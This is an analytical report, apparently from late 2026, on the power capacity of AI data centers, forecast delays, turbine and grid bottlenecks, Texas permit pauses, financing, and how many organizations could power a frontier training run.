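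The first export approval for G42's own use, in November 2025, was much smaller. The US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At Colossus 2, 110,000 of these chips added about 250 megawatts of IT power, so 35,000 would need about 80 megawatts. That is roughly half of the first threshold, although the chips would provide slightly more computing capacity than Horinger has.

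Humain, which develops an Arabic model called ALLaM, said in 2025 that it wanted 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030. Part of its capacity is for tenants. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt data center with xAI, whose capacity would count toward xAI's total. Humain could use the 1.9 gigawatts for a one-gigawatt training run only if it kept most of the capacity for itself and obtained export licenses for the chips to fill it.

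### Mistral and the EU's gigafactories

Britain and Germany once led in supercomputing but now play only a marginal role in AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known model developer. In early 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GB300 chips for a 44-megawatt data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. These chips would need about 31 megawatts of IT power and could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

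Mistral has also arranged to use a site in Borlänge, Sweden, from 2027, and aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of that year. If that is facility power at a PUE of 1.4, it would provide about 143 megawatts of IT power across multiple sites, slightly below the first threshold. In May 2025, Mistral, Nvidia, the Emirati fund MGX and the French public bank Bpifrance proposed a much larger campus near Paris, with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, which would begin opening in 2028. The project is still at the announced stage, and other companies could use much of the capacity.

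Mistral can buy Nvidia chips without the restrictions that apply to Chinese companies, so money is a more immediate limit. One gigawatt of IT power would cost $38 billion at Epoch AI's rate, about 46 times the loan for Bruyères-le-Châtel. Grid connections could also cause delays. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies.

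The EU wants to help with publicly supported computing centers called AI gigafactories. In 2025, the European Commission planned for about 100,000 advanced chips at each, which would need around 230 megawatts of IT power if they were GB300s. A developer could repeat the largest publicly estimated training run at one gigafactory if it could use most of the center for several months. At Abilene's pace of 29 months, a gigafactory started in January 2027 would be ready in mid-2029, with less than a quarter of the power needed for a one-gigawatt run.

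## Promised dates and delivered capacity

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American data centers to reach one gigawatt of facility power in 2026, the last in July. All five missed their forecast month. By early December 2026 three had probably passed one gigawatt, two to four months late, and a fourth was on course to reach it in April 2027. Microsoft has no known plan to bring the fifth, its site in Fayetteville, Georgia, to one gigawatt.

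### The five-site forecast

These dates should have been easy to predict, because all five sites already had buildings running and the forecast extended at most eight months ahead. The first table compares the forecast with IT power, which limits how large a model a site can train.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Passed 1 GW of IT power | IT power, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | October 2026 | 1,037 MW |
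| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | February 2026 | November 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | No known plan | 636 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Expected July 2028 | 676 MW |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | July 2026 | No known plan | 824 MW |

These are also the five largest operating AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. Two campuses in Johor, Malaysia, come next, with 473 and 422 megawatts. The order at the top changed during November. On November 6, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

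The Prometheus figure is the least certain of the five. Epoch AI raised it from 471 to 676 megawatts as of November 30 because, according to documents, two gas plants would be fully running by then. Drone images from September showed that one of those plants, Socrates North, had its turbines installed but not yet operating.

The forecast was for facility power, so a fair test must include cooling and losses. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* reproduces Epoch AI's facility figures for the finished sites. Dividing these figures by the planned IT power gives a PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle, 1.3 for Prometheus, 1.35 for both Colossus 2 and Fairwater Atlanta, and 1.4 for Abilene.

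| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Passed 1 GW of facility power | Delay | Facility power, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | About 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months | About 1,680 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | No known plan | | About 860 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Expected April 2027 | 11 months | About 880 MW |
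| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months | About 1,150 MW |

Three sites pass when measured by facility power. Only two pass when measured by IT power, because about 330 megawatts of Abilene's capacity goes to cooling and losses. Delays also depend on the measure. New Carlisle was two months late in facility power and nine months late in IT power.

Fairwater Atlanta fails on both measures. Epoch AI had called it a borderline case from the start, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now gives the final size as 636 megawatts of IT power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but it is unclear whether Microsoft will be their tenant.

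Epoch AI made the forecast and also estimated the results, so this is not a fully independent test. It considers an error of a factor of 1.4 normal, and an error that size could move every site except Colossus 2 across the one-gigawatt line in facility power. Its records can also lag behind events. Oracle announced on September 10 that 618 megawatts were ready at Abilene, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* does not show the increase until October 28.

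### Half on the due date

Counting the sites that passed one gigawatt doesn't show how close the others came. A better measure is how much of the promised 5 gigawatts existed at a given time, counting at most one gigawatt per site.

At the end of their forecast months, the five sites together had about 2.6 gigawatts of facility power, or 51% of what Epoch AI expected. New Carlisle was closest to its forecast, with about 750 megawatts at the end of January. Colossus 2 had only about 320 megawatts at the end of February. By the end of July, when all five sites should have been finished, the share had risen to 78%. By the end of November it was 95%, or about 91% if the second gas plant at Prometheus was late.

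Most of the capacity therefore arrived, but months late. A training run planned for a particular month would have had about half the expected power, even though the total for the year fell only slightly short.

### From groundbreaking to one gigawatt

Epoch AI measures build times from the first visible land clearing to the first evidence of one gigawatt of facility power. High-resolution satellite images are sporadic, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time Epoch AI can tell it has passed one.

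| Site | Land clearing | First buildings running | 1 GW of facility power | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 29 months |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | September 2025 | Expected April 2027 | 60 months |

In November 2025 Epoch AI gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for build times, and its newsletter headline that month was that they "can be 2 years or less". So far only Colossus 2 has been built in under two years, and it took about four months longer than the 12 months xAI had projected. xAI also had a head start because it began with an existing building and ran turbines without air permits, which led to a lawsuit in Mississippi. Prometheus has taken longer partly because Meta broke ground there in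 2022, before the rush to build for AI.

The time from a campus's first running building to one gigawatt varies less. It was eight months at Colossus 2, nine at New Carlisle and 13 at Abilene. A campus with nothing running in December 2026 is therefore unlikely to reach one gigawatt before August 2027.

### Turbines and transformers

At Prometheus, some buildings were finished before their power plants. Meta houses many of its chips there in large tents, and each group of six tents has its own gas plant. In May 2026, several tents beside the Socrates South plant were structurally complete, but the plant was still under construction. Infrared video from August 31 showed about 139 of the plant's 200 megawatts operating and heat rising from four of the six tents.

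Twelve more tents farther north also looked complete in August but had no power. Epoch AI expects six of them to get power from the Socrates the Younger plant, but not until July 2028. If that date is right, Meta will have had those six tents standing for almost two years before it can run chips in them.

A developer that orders a large turbine today may wait even longer. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, shipped 3 gigawatts of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and signed orders and reservations for 20 gigawatts more. That brought its total under contract to 116 gigawatts, almost six years of production at its current capacity of 20 gigawatts a year. EUCI quotes GE Vernova's chief executive as saying that 2031 is already "more than halfway" contracted. The company plans to raise its capacity to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030.

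Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that turbine manufacturers are largely sold out years in advance, with gas exporters and utilities competing for the same machines. New orders for large turbines will supply little power to data centers due in 2027 or 2028. Developers of those data centers need turbines they have already ordered, or smaller engines and turbines like those at Stargate Frontier and Southaven.

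Sites on the grid need large transformers to lower the voltage. At Abilene, Epoch AI found the one-gigawatt substation unfinished in September 2025 and close to completion in January 2026. The older substation could support only the first two buildings. The third building appeared to have its power and cooling equipment in January, but probably did not start running until May. The wait for the new substation may have caused the delay, but construction inside the building could explain it just as well.

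### Grid connections

Texas stopped approving grid connections for data centers in August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection and barred further approvals until the audit was finished (Foley, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). In response, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, paused its connection process (Thornton and Warner, *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit*, 2026).

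Abbott had a reasonable case for an audit. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centers. That is close to the average load of the United States, so most of the projects will never be built. But a pause also delays serious developers, who cannot easily prove they are serious before an audit.

Data centers with a grid connection still need enough power plants in the region. PJM's capacity auction for 2028/29 fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what the grid operator needs for reliability. PJM also has to plan for data centers that disconnect suddenly. Data Center Frontier reports that a fault on a line in Ashburn, Virginia, caused data centers to switch to backup power, which removed more than 3 gigawatts of demand from the grid within seconds. No dedicated reliability standards cover how such large customers should behave during a fault. New standards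 could add another step before data centers are connected.

Some companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by starting without one. Walton (2026), in *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant to serve Meta*, reports that the plant will begin operating in 2027 without a grid connection and could get one later. Meta has to pay all of the plant's costs.

### Permits and the Texas pause

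For seven weeks, Texas data center developers who could not get a grid connection could still apply to build their own gas plants. On September 21, Governor Abbott extended his pause to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest in a series of steps to slow data centers before the November election.

Accounts differ on how complete the pause was. Two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental regulator said it was complying with the order (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The 35 actions are compatible with Thomas's finding that no gas plants were approved during the pause,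 since a permitting action need not be a final approval.

Abbott lost the election, and in mid-November the regulator began approving permits again (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Within a week it approved about 5 gigawatts of on-site gas, including the larger plant for Stargate Frontier. That brought the permitted total in Texas to about 26 gigawatts, equal to nearly a third of the capacity of all the gas plants now operating in the state.

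Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa takes office on January 19. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for Texans. Her proposals include requiring union labor and ending nondisclosure agreements. Thomas estimates that the regulator could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts before she takes office. The upper end depends on a December 16 vote on a Chevron plant that would supply Microsoft.

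A new pause would have little effect on most of the permitted plants, because the state is not holding them up. Only about 3 of the 26 gigawatts are operating or under construction, and the rest still need a developer or customer to go ahead.

The pause matters much more for a campus under construction without all its permits. Nexus Data Centers is building one for Anthropic south of Dallas, with no utility connection and a planned 1.6-gigawatt gas plant. The campus's only air permit covers about 490 megawatts, which could support at most 350 megawatts of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. In mid-November, an application for a much larger plant was still pending. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments there, so a long pause could leave Google supporting a campus with less than a third of its planned power.

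Thomas found from satellite images that SpaceX took a different risk near Brownsville by starting to install temporary turbines before it received a permit for them in November. SpaceX seems to have lost less time than developers who waited for approval.

### Local opposition

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3 (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. The measures were on ballots in ten states, and more than half of the 40 results favoring limits came from Ohio.

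| Result on November 3 | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums approved | 3 |
| Other limits approved, such as zoning rules or voter approval | 5 |
| Nonbinding statements of opposition approved | 2 |
| Nonbinding statements of support defeated | 7 |
| Rezoning and other binding measures defeated | 6 |

In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) links the results to worries about electricity costs and local control. Nine of the 40 votes had no legal force, and places that hold such votes are probably more hostile than average. But in a March Gallup poll, 71% of American adults opposed AI data centers in their local area.

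Opposition has also halted a proposed 360-megawatt campus at a former power plant in Montgomery County, Maryland, through a six-month moratorium that the developer is challenging. Most local bans will probably affect capacity due in 2028 and later more than capacity due in 2027, because developers of sites due in 2027 normally have their land and zoning already. Developers can also look for a town that would accept the project, but they would have to start the approvals again.

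### Financing

Financially strong companies can still borrow, but at higher interest rates. The bonds for Meta's El Paso campus carry an extra 0.4 percentage points of interest, or about $48 million a year on $12 billion of debt. Based on Cleanview's revenue estimate, a one-gigawatt AI site could bring in that much in less than two days, so higher interest alone is unlikely to stop such a project.

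Collateral is a bigger problem for companies with weaker credit. Oracle might have to post $7 billion or more in Wisconsin, depending on its credit rating. That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimated construction cost for a gigawatt of IT power. Oracle is challenging the rule that prevents utilities from waiving the collateral requirement. Smaller developers may not be able to raise the money. SB Energy, for example, still has to raise most of the money for its contracted projects.

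### A discount for 2027 and 2028

A reasonable discount is about a quarter for capacity promised by the end of 2027 and about half for capacity promised for 2028. The 2027 figure applies to sites that already have buildings running or nearly complete, as the five sites did in November 2025. Those sites were 49% short of their promised capacity on their due dates and 22% short at the end of July, about three and a half months after their average due date. Many of the dates companies give fall late in the year, so a count in December 2027 would include many projects that had only recently come due.

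The discount for 2028 relies more on judgment. Many sites planned for that year have no foundations or lack permits, and their plans have more time to change. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has already slipped. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, but warned that the estimate was unusually speculative. A year later, the projection was about 2.7 gigawatts of facility power in May 2028, a capacity reduction of 18% and a delay of about eight months.

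Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 2,064 megawatts of IT power for Hyperion in late 2029, while the November ranking listed 1,632 megawatts in 2028. Meta may be building more, building later, or both. Four of OpenAI's campuses, with about 5 gigawatts of IT power in total, are due in late 2028. A four-month delay would push their last buildings into 2029.

Even if the five sites had been chosen at random, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Epoch AI instead picked the sites closest to one gigawatt, and all five needed equipment from the same strained suppliers. Some builders also beat expectations. In August Epoch AI projected no further growth at Colossus 2 until February 2027, but by the end of November it counted another 300 megawatts there. A discount of a quarter or a half is therefore more useful for a total across many companies than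 for a single campus.

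## How many organizations could power a frontier training run

Seven American companies probably had enough power in December 2026 to repeat the largest publicly estimated training run. The number that could power a one-gigawatt run ranges from one to seven, depending mostly on how much other work a company would be willing to stop.

### Rules for the count

The count uses the three thresholds set out earlier: 150 megawatts, one gigawatt and two gigawatts of IT power. It depends on the date because sites are growing quickly. The first two sites to pass one gigawatt of IT power did so only in October and November 2026. The table below shows the count in December 2026 for the two lower thresholds and at the end of 2028 for two gigawatts. Based on past delays, it discounts capacity that is not yet running by a quarter for 2027 and by half for 2028.

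The list depends most on whether it counts owners or users of computing capacity. The large owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Epoch AI found that the first five owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But a list of owners leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which train on rented chips. This section counts users, and only those that train their own general-purpose models.

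A company also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, so "Yes" in the table means that a third of the capacity it uses would be enough for the run. "By diverting work" means the run would need more than a third. "With customers' capacity" means the company would have to take back chips that it rents to others.

| Organization | Capacity for its own AI work, December 2026 | 150 MW now | 1 GW now | 2 GW by end of 2028 |
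|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 3.3 GW | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Yes |
| OpenAI | At least 2.5 GW | Yes | By diverting work | Yes |
| Anthropic | About 2 GW, plus up to 1.1 GW from SpaceX at short notice | Yes | By diverting work | Yes |
| Meta | About 2.2 GW | Yes | By diverting work | By diverting work |
| SpaceX | 0.2 to 0.7 GW after leases | Probably | With customers' capacity | By diverting work |
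| Amazon | 0.2 to 0.4 GW for training | Yes | With customers' capacity | With customers' capacity |
| Microsoft | 0.1 to 0.6 GW for training | Probably | With customers' capacity | With customers' capacity |

One company could power a one-gigawatt training run without disrupting its other work. Four could if they diverted capacity from that work, and seven could if they also took capacity from customers. For a two-gigawatt run in 2028, the numbers are three, five and seven.

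The Google and Meta figures are the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.6 million, and Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 1 million. That was roughly 1.6 gigawatts for DeepMind and 1 gigawatt for Meta's lab. World computing capacity has been tripling each year while computing per watt improves by about 40%, so power roughly doubles each year. Applying that growth to both labs gives the figures in the table. A third of Google's 3.3 gigawatts is 1.1, so Google would fail the strict one-gigawatt test if the estimate were 10% too high.

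OpenAI and Anthropic may have more than the table shows, because their figures cover only capacity that outsiders can trace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for each by the end of 2026. If those forecasts are right, three companies could power a one-gigawatt run without disrupting their other work.

### Tenants, landlords and other borderline cases

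Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX does not affect the count. Without the Colossus chips, Anthropic would lose as much as a third of its known capacity, but New Carlisle alone has just over a gigawatt, under a contract that runs to 2036. To pass the two-gigawatt test without SpaceX, Anthropic would need about 6 gigawatts in total, which it would reach if a third of its remaining 12 gigawatts of contracted capacity arrived by the end of 2028. However, a gigawatt at New Carlisle provides only about two-thirds as much computing as a gigawatt at Abilene, because Amazon's chips there are less efficient than Nvidia's.

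SpaceX has the largest running site in the world but has rented out much of it. Besides Anthropic, its tenants include Google, which pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026, and the startup Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month. If both rent at Colossus 2 and pay the same price per chip, they take about 280 of its 1,246 megawatts. Anthropic's June agreement covered roughly another 220, which would leave SpaceX about 740. If Anthropic's later agreements raised its total at the two Memphis sites to 1.1 gigawatts, about 800 megawatts of that would be at Colossus 2, leaving SpaceX only about 170 there. SpaceX could still repeat the largest known run with that much, but it would have to stop nearly everything else.

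SpaceX can give 90 days' notice to recover the capacity it leases to Anthropic by the end of May 2027. It could then use more than a gigawatt across its two Memphis sites, even if Google and Reflection keep their leases. SpaceX has more than a gigawatt today if leased capacity is included, but the amount it can use itself is well below that.

Amazon and Microsoft own far more capacity than SpaceX, but they have promised large parts of it to other developers. Amazon could not train a model at New Carlisle without breaking its agreement with Anthropic. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, which would be enough for a large run, but it has committed them to OpenAI and does not train frontier models. Oracle's chips would change the count only if OpenAI stopped paying and another developer took over the lease.

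ByteDance is the most likely eighth member of the list, especially if it trains on Nvidia chips rented abroad. Mistral, G42 and Humain are still below the lowest threshold.

### Outside counts

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon official who supported xAI in the lawsuit over its turbines, counted Grok among only four proprietary frontier models fit for national security work. Accounts differ on how many models can support critical work on classified networks. Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* quotes a government memo that lists Grok as one of three, while The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* puts the number at four.

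The other three models are probably Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that the Pentagon also made awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the day xAI announced its contract.

Four companies could power a one-gigawatt run by diverting work, the same number as on the Pentagon's list, but that is a coincidence. Meta is on the power list and probably not on the Pentagon's, and the reverse is true of SpaceX. The Pentagon's choices also depend on politics. Staff could choose among three frontier models on its AI platform in September, according to SecureWorld (2026). Claude was missing because Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against its use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

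Stanley's statement is better evidence that electricity alone is not enough. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have the electricity to repeat the largest known run, and Meta's lab had more computing capacity than xAI at the end of 2025. If none of their models was among the four, they must have lacked something else, such as good researchers or methods, or a proprietary model that the Pentagon wanted.

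Published gigawatt tallies give very different totals for the same companies. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI lab as the five developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), an investment memo, reproduces a tally by Aymeric Roucher that adds Microsoft. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts only deals with a disclosed gigawatt figure.

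| Developer | In use at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's estimates | Roucher, May 2026 | Air Street Press, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 15.3 GW | 26 GW |
| Google DeepMind | About 1.6 GW | 6.0 GW | |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | 5.1 GW | 6 GW |
| Meta | About 1 GW | 3.8 GW | |
| SpaceX (xAI) | About 0.7 GW | 1.5 GW | |
| Microsoft | | 2.0 GW | |

OpenAI's figure grows almost 14-fold across the table because the tallies count capacity at different stages of development. Roucher's total must include planned sites, since OpenAI had far less than 15 gigawatts running in May. The 26 gigawatts come from chip supply agreements with Nvidia (10), Broadcom (10) and AMD (6). Air Street Press itself warns that ordering GPUs is not the same as having a cluster. Some of those chips have no building yet, and others will go into sites that OpenAI has leased separately.

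Anthropic's figure of 1.4 gigawatts, among the smallest, is open to doubt because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. It would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Either way, Anthropic's capacity was far above the 150-megawatt threshold.

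### The argument that power keeps out newcomers

Several writers have argued that electricity will determine who can develop frontier AI. Matt Perault (2025) warns in *Speed-to-Power* that energy could become AI's new "moat", because large companies can sign long contracts for a region's future supply while startups pay more and wait longer. Perault works on AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups and would benefit from the cheaper access he proposes. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also predicted that the use of computing would become concentrated in a few leading companies.

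The argument has four steps:

1. A frontier training run needs a large block of power.
2. Few organizations can obtain such a block within two years.
3. Newcomers cannot rent one on workable terms.
4. Therefore, only a few organizations can compete at the frontier.

Power keeps newcomers out only if they have more trouble getting it than established companies do. A general shortage of electricity would slow the whole industry's growth, but a newcomer could still outbid an established company for a site.

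### Small runs and large companies

Current runs suggest that a frontier run may not need a large block of power. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a total that about 45 megawatts of H100s could perform in three months. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Less than two years later, 45 megawatts is an ordinary size for a data center.

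A company needs far more power than its final training run uses. OpenAI's research and development alone used close to a gigawatt at the end of 2025, to run the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s. A newcomer with a single 150-megawatt cluster could repeat the largest known run, but it would have about a sixth of OpenAI's power for the experiments used to decide what to train.

The capacity a developer needs to keep up has also risen quickly. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, when it was widely considered the leader. At the end of 2025, SpaceX's lab had the least computing of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, and it needed about 0.7 gigawatts. Anthropic's computing grew from the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later.

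The premise is therefore wrong for a single run but roughly right for a company that wants to compete for several years. Better algorithms could weaken the premise further, because a newcomer can copy published methods without repeating the failed experiments behind them. But the leaders keep many methods secret, so the newcomer would still have to do a lot of its own research.

### Obtaining power within two years

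Good evidence shows that power is hard to get quickly. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that waits for transformers, which were 24 to 30 months before the AI boom, have grown to four or five years, and that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation. The Information reported that the Texas grid could supply only eight buildings at Abilene without new transmission lines. Transformers were so hard to obtain that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own.

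Turbine manufacturers have reasons to expand slowly. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that a turbine factory has to earn back its cost over decades. In the early 2000s, companies such as GE and Siemens expanded for a surge in electricity demand that never came, and the overcapacity almost ruined them. If manufacturers expect the AI boom to be short, they will add less capacity than AI companies want.

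Quickly built on-site power is the main evidence against the premise. xAI was founded only in 2023, and a lack of grid power did not stop it from building Colossus 2. But it had Musk's access to money, an existing building and a willingness to run turbines without air permits. A company that tried the same thing in late 2026 would find turbine makers largely sold out, and a federal judge is unconvinced that such turbines are exempt from air permits.

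A newcomer may not need to build, because companies that do not train models already control many suitable sites. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic, each with 168 to 430 megawatts of IT power. Any one of them could support a repeat of the largest known run. The sites' developers had the grid connections and permits before Anthropic needed them. In Texas, the developer Hut 8 has leased 704 megawatts to one tenant for 15 years. At that contract's average price, 150 megawatts would cost about $280 million a year, excluding chips.

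The premise holds for a new campus of a gigawatt or more. It is much weaker for the few hundred megawatts a newcomer would probably start with, as long as a data center developer would accept the newcomer as a tenant.

### Renting on workable terms

Almost every leading independent developer began by renting its computing capacity. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

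The five largest developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates existed worldwide. The other 10 million would be enough for more than 50 clusters, each with as much computing as 150 megawatts supports at Abilene. Much of this computing runs recommendation systems and other products, or is in clusters too small for a frontier run, so only a fraction is available to rent.

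Reflection AI's spending shows that a startup can rent a useful amount of computing power. At Google's price per chip, its $150 million a month would pay for about 18,000 chips using 40 megawatts. In 90 days, those chips could complete about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Those three months would cost $450 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

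Price is the first serious obstacle to doing this on a larger scale. Google's agreement with SpaceX costs about $4.50 an hour for the equivalent of one H100. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 under multiyear contracts in 2025. Rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, which explains only a small part of the difference. Matching OpenAI's research computing capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $11 billion a year at $1.35 an hour, or $35 billion at SpaceX's price.

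Developers need good credit to get cheaper, longer contracts, and established developers have help with this that newcomers may not get. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease. Broadcom, which helps make those chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest portion covered by Broadcom's promise pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference would be $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because the lenders it covers are also repaid first.

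The $4.5 billion also shows that some investors will lend against Anthropic's payments alone. But Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue when it arranged the financing, and a newcomer might have none. Broadcom and Google benefit from selling more of Google's chips, so they could support a newcomer too, but probably only one that seemed likely to become a large customer.

Termination rights are the other problem. The 90 days' notice in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX is about as long as the training run assumed in this report. A tenant that received notice just after starting a run could finish it, but would then have no chips to serve that model or train the next one. Short-term rental is therefore a workable way to train one model, but a much riskier basis for a business.

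Newcomers may also find less to rent each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If that happened, the rental market that weakens the argument today would mostly belong to the companies newcomers were trying to challenge.

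Given these corrections, the power needed for current training runs does not limit the frontier to a few organizations. Power could do so if competing requires a gigawatt or more under long-term contracts, but even then a newcomer's main obstacle may be its creditworthiness.

### Power, chips or capital

Experts disagree about which shortage matters most, and some have changed their minds. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that power would limit AI's growth first, followed by chip manufacturing. By December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers were arguing in a newsletter, listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

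| Main limit | Who argues for it | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Power | CSIS, a Washington think tank | Electricity supply is the tightest limit on US computing capacity |
| Delivery of power | Works in Progress, a magazine | The United States has enough electricity but cannot get it to data centers |
| Chips, then power | Sam Altman of OpenAI, in TBPN Digest | Chips were the limit in early 2026, and energy probably would be by 2027 |
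| Capital | The Information | A gigawatt can cost $50 billion, and funding is slow to arrange |

The CSIS position comes from *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, and the point about delivery comes from Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026) adds that TSMC alone makes 90% of the most advanced chips and needs 12 to 18 months to get a new factory working well. The case for capital comes from The Information, which introduced a panel of executives from three cloud companies that need to raise large sums themselves.

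Most of these arguments are about the size of the whole industry. Even if electricity were unlimited, many of the same organizations would still lack the chips and capital to enter. At Epoch AI's rates, servers and networks for 150 megawatts cost about $3.9 billion, 14 times a year's rent for the building at Hut 8's price. A company that cannot raise the money for chips would gain little from a cheap grid connection.

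Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for a program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. That argument is convincing for Anthropic and probably for OpenAI, but the loans are weak evidence about a company with neither revenue nor a powerful supplier behind it.

Chinese developers have electricity but too few good chips. Mistral can buy Nvidia's chips but has much less money than its American rivals. In late 2025, Microsoft had money and chips but too few finished buildings with power. Of these cases, power was the main limit only for Microsoft, which was already very large. This suggests that a lack of power does more to slow the leaders than to keep others out.

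Better data on idle equipment would provide a stronger test of whether power or chips are the main limit. A power shortage should leave chips in storage waiting for buildings and lengthen the delay between buying a chip and using it, while a chip shortage should leave finished buildings empty. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that its installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, which is evidence against a power shortage there. Epoch AI has little data on such delays elsewhere. Its estimate of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 falls from 16 million H100-equivalents to 12 million if it assumes a typical delay of two quarters instead of one.

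Rents could also help show whether power limits the number of frontier developers. A shortage of power should raise rents for buildings with a grid connection faster than it raises chip prices. The most direct evidence would come from a new developer with several billion dollars and a firm order for chips but no site. If it could lease a few hundred megawatts within a year at about the price Anthropic pays, power would not be the limit.
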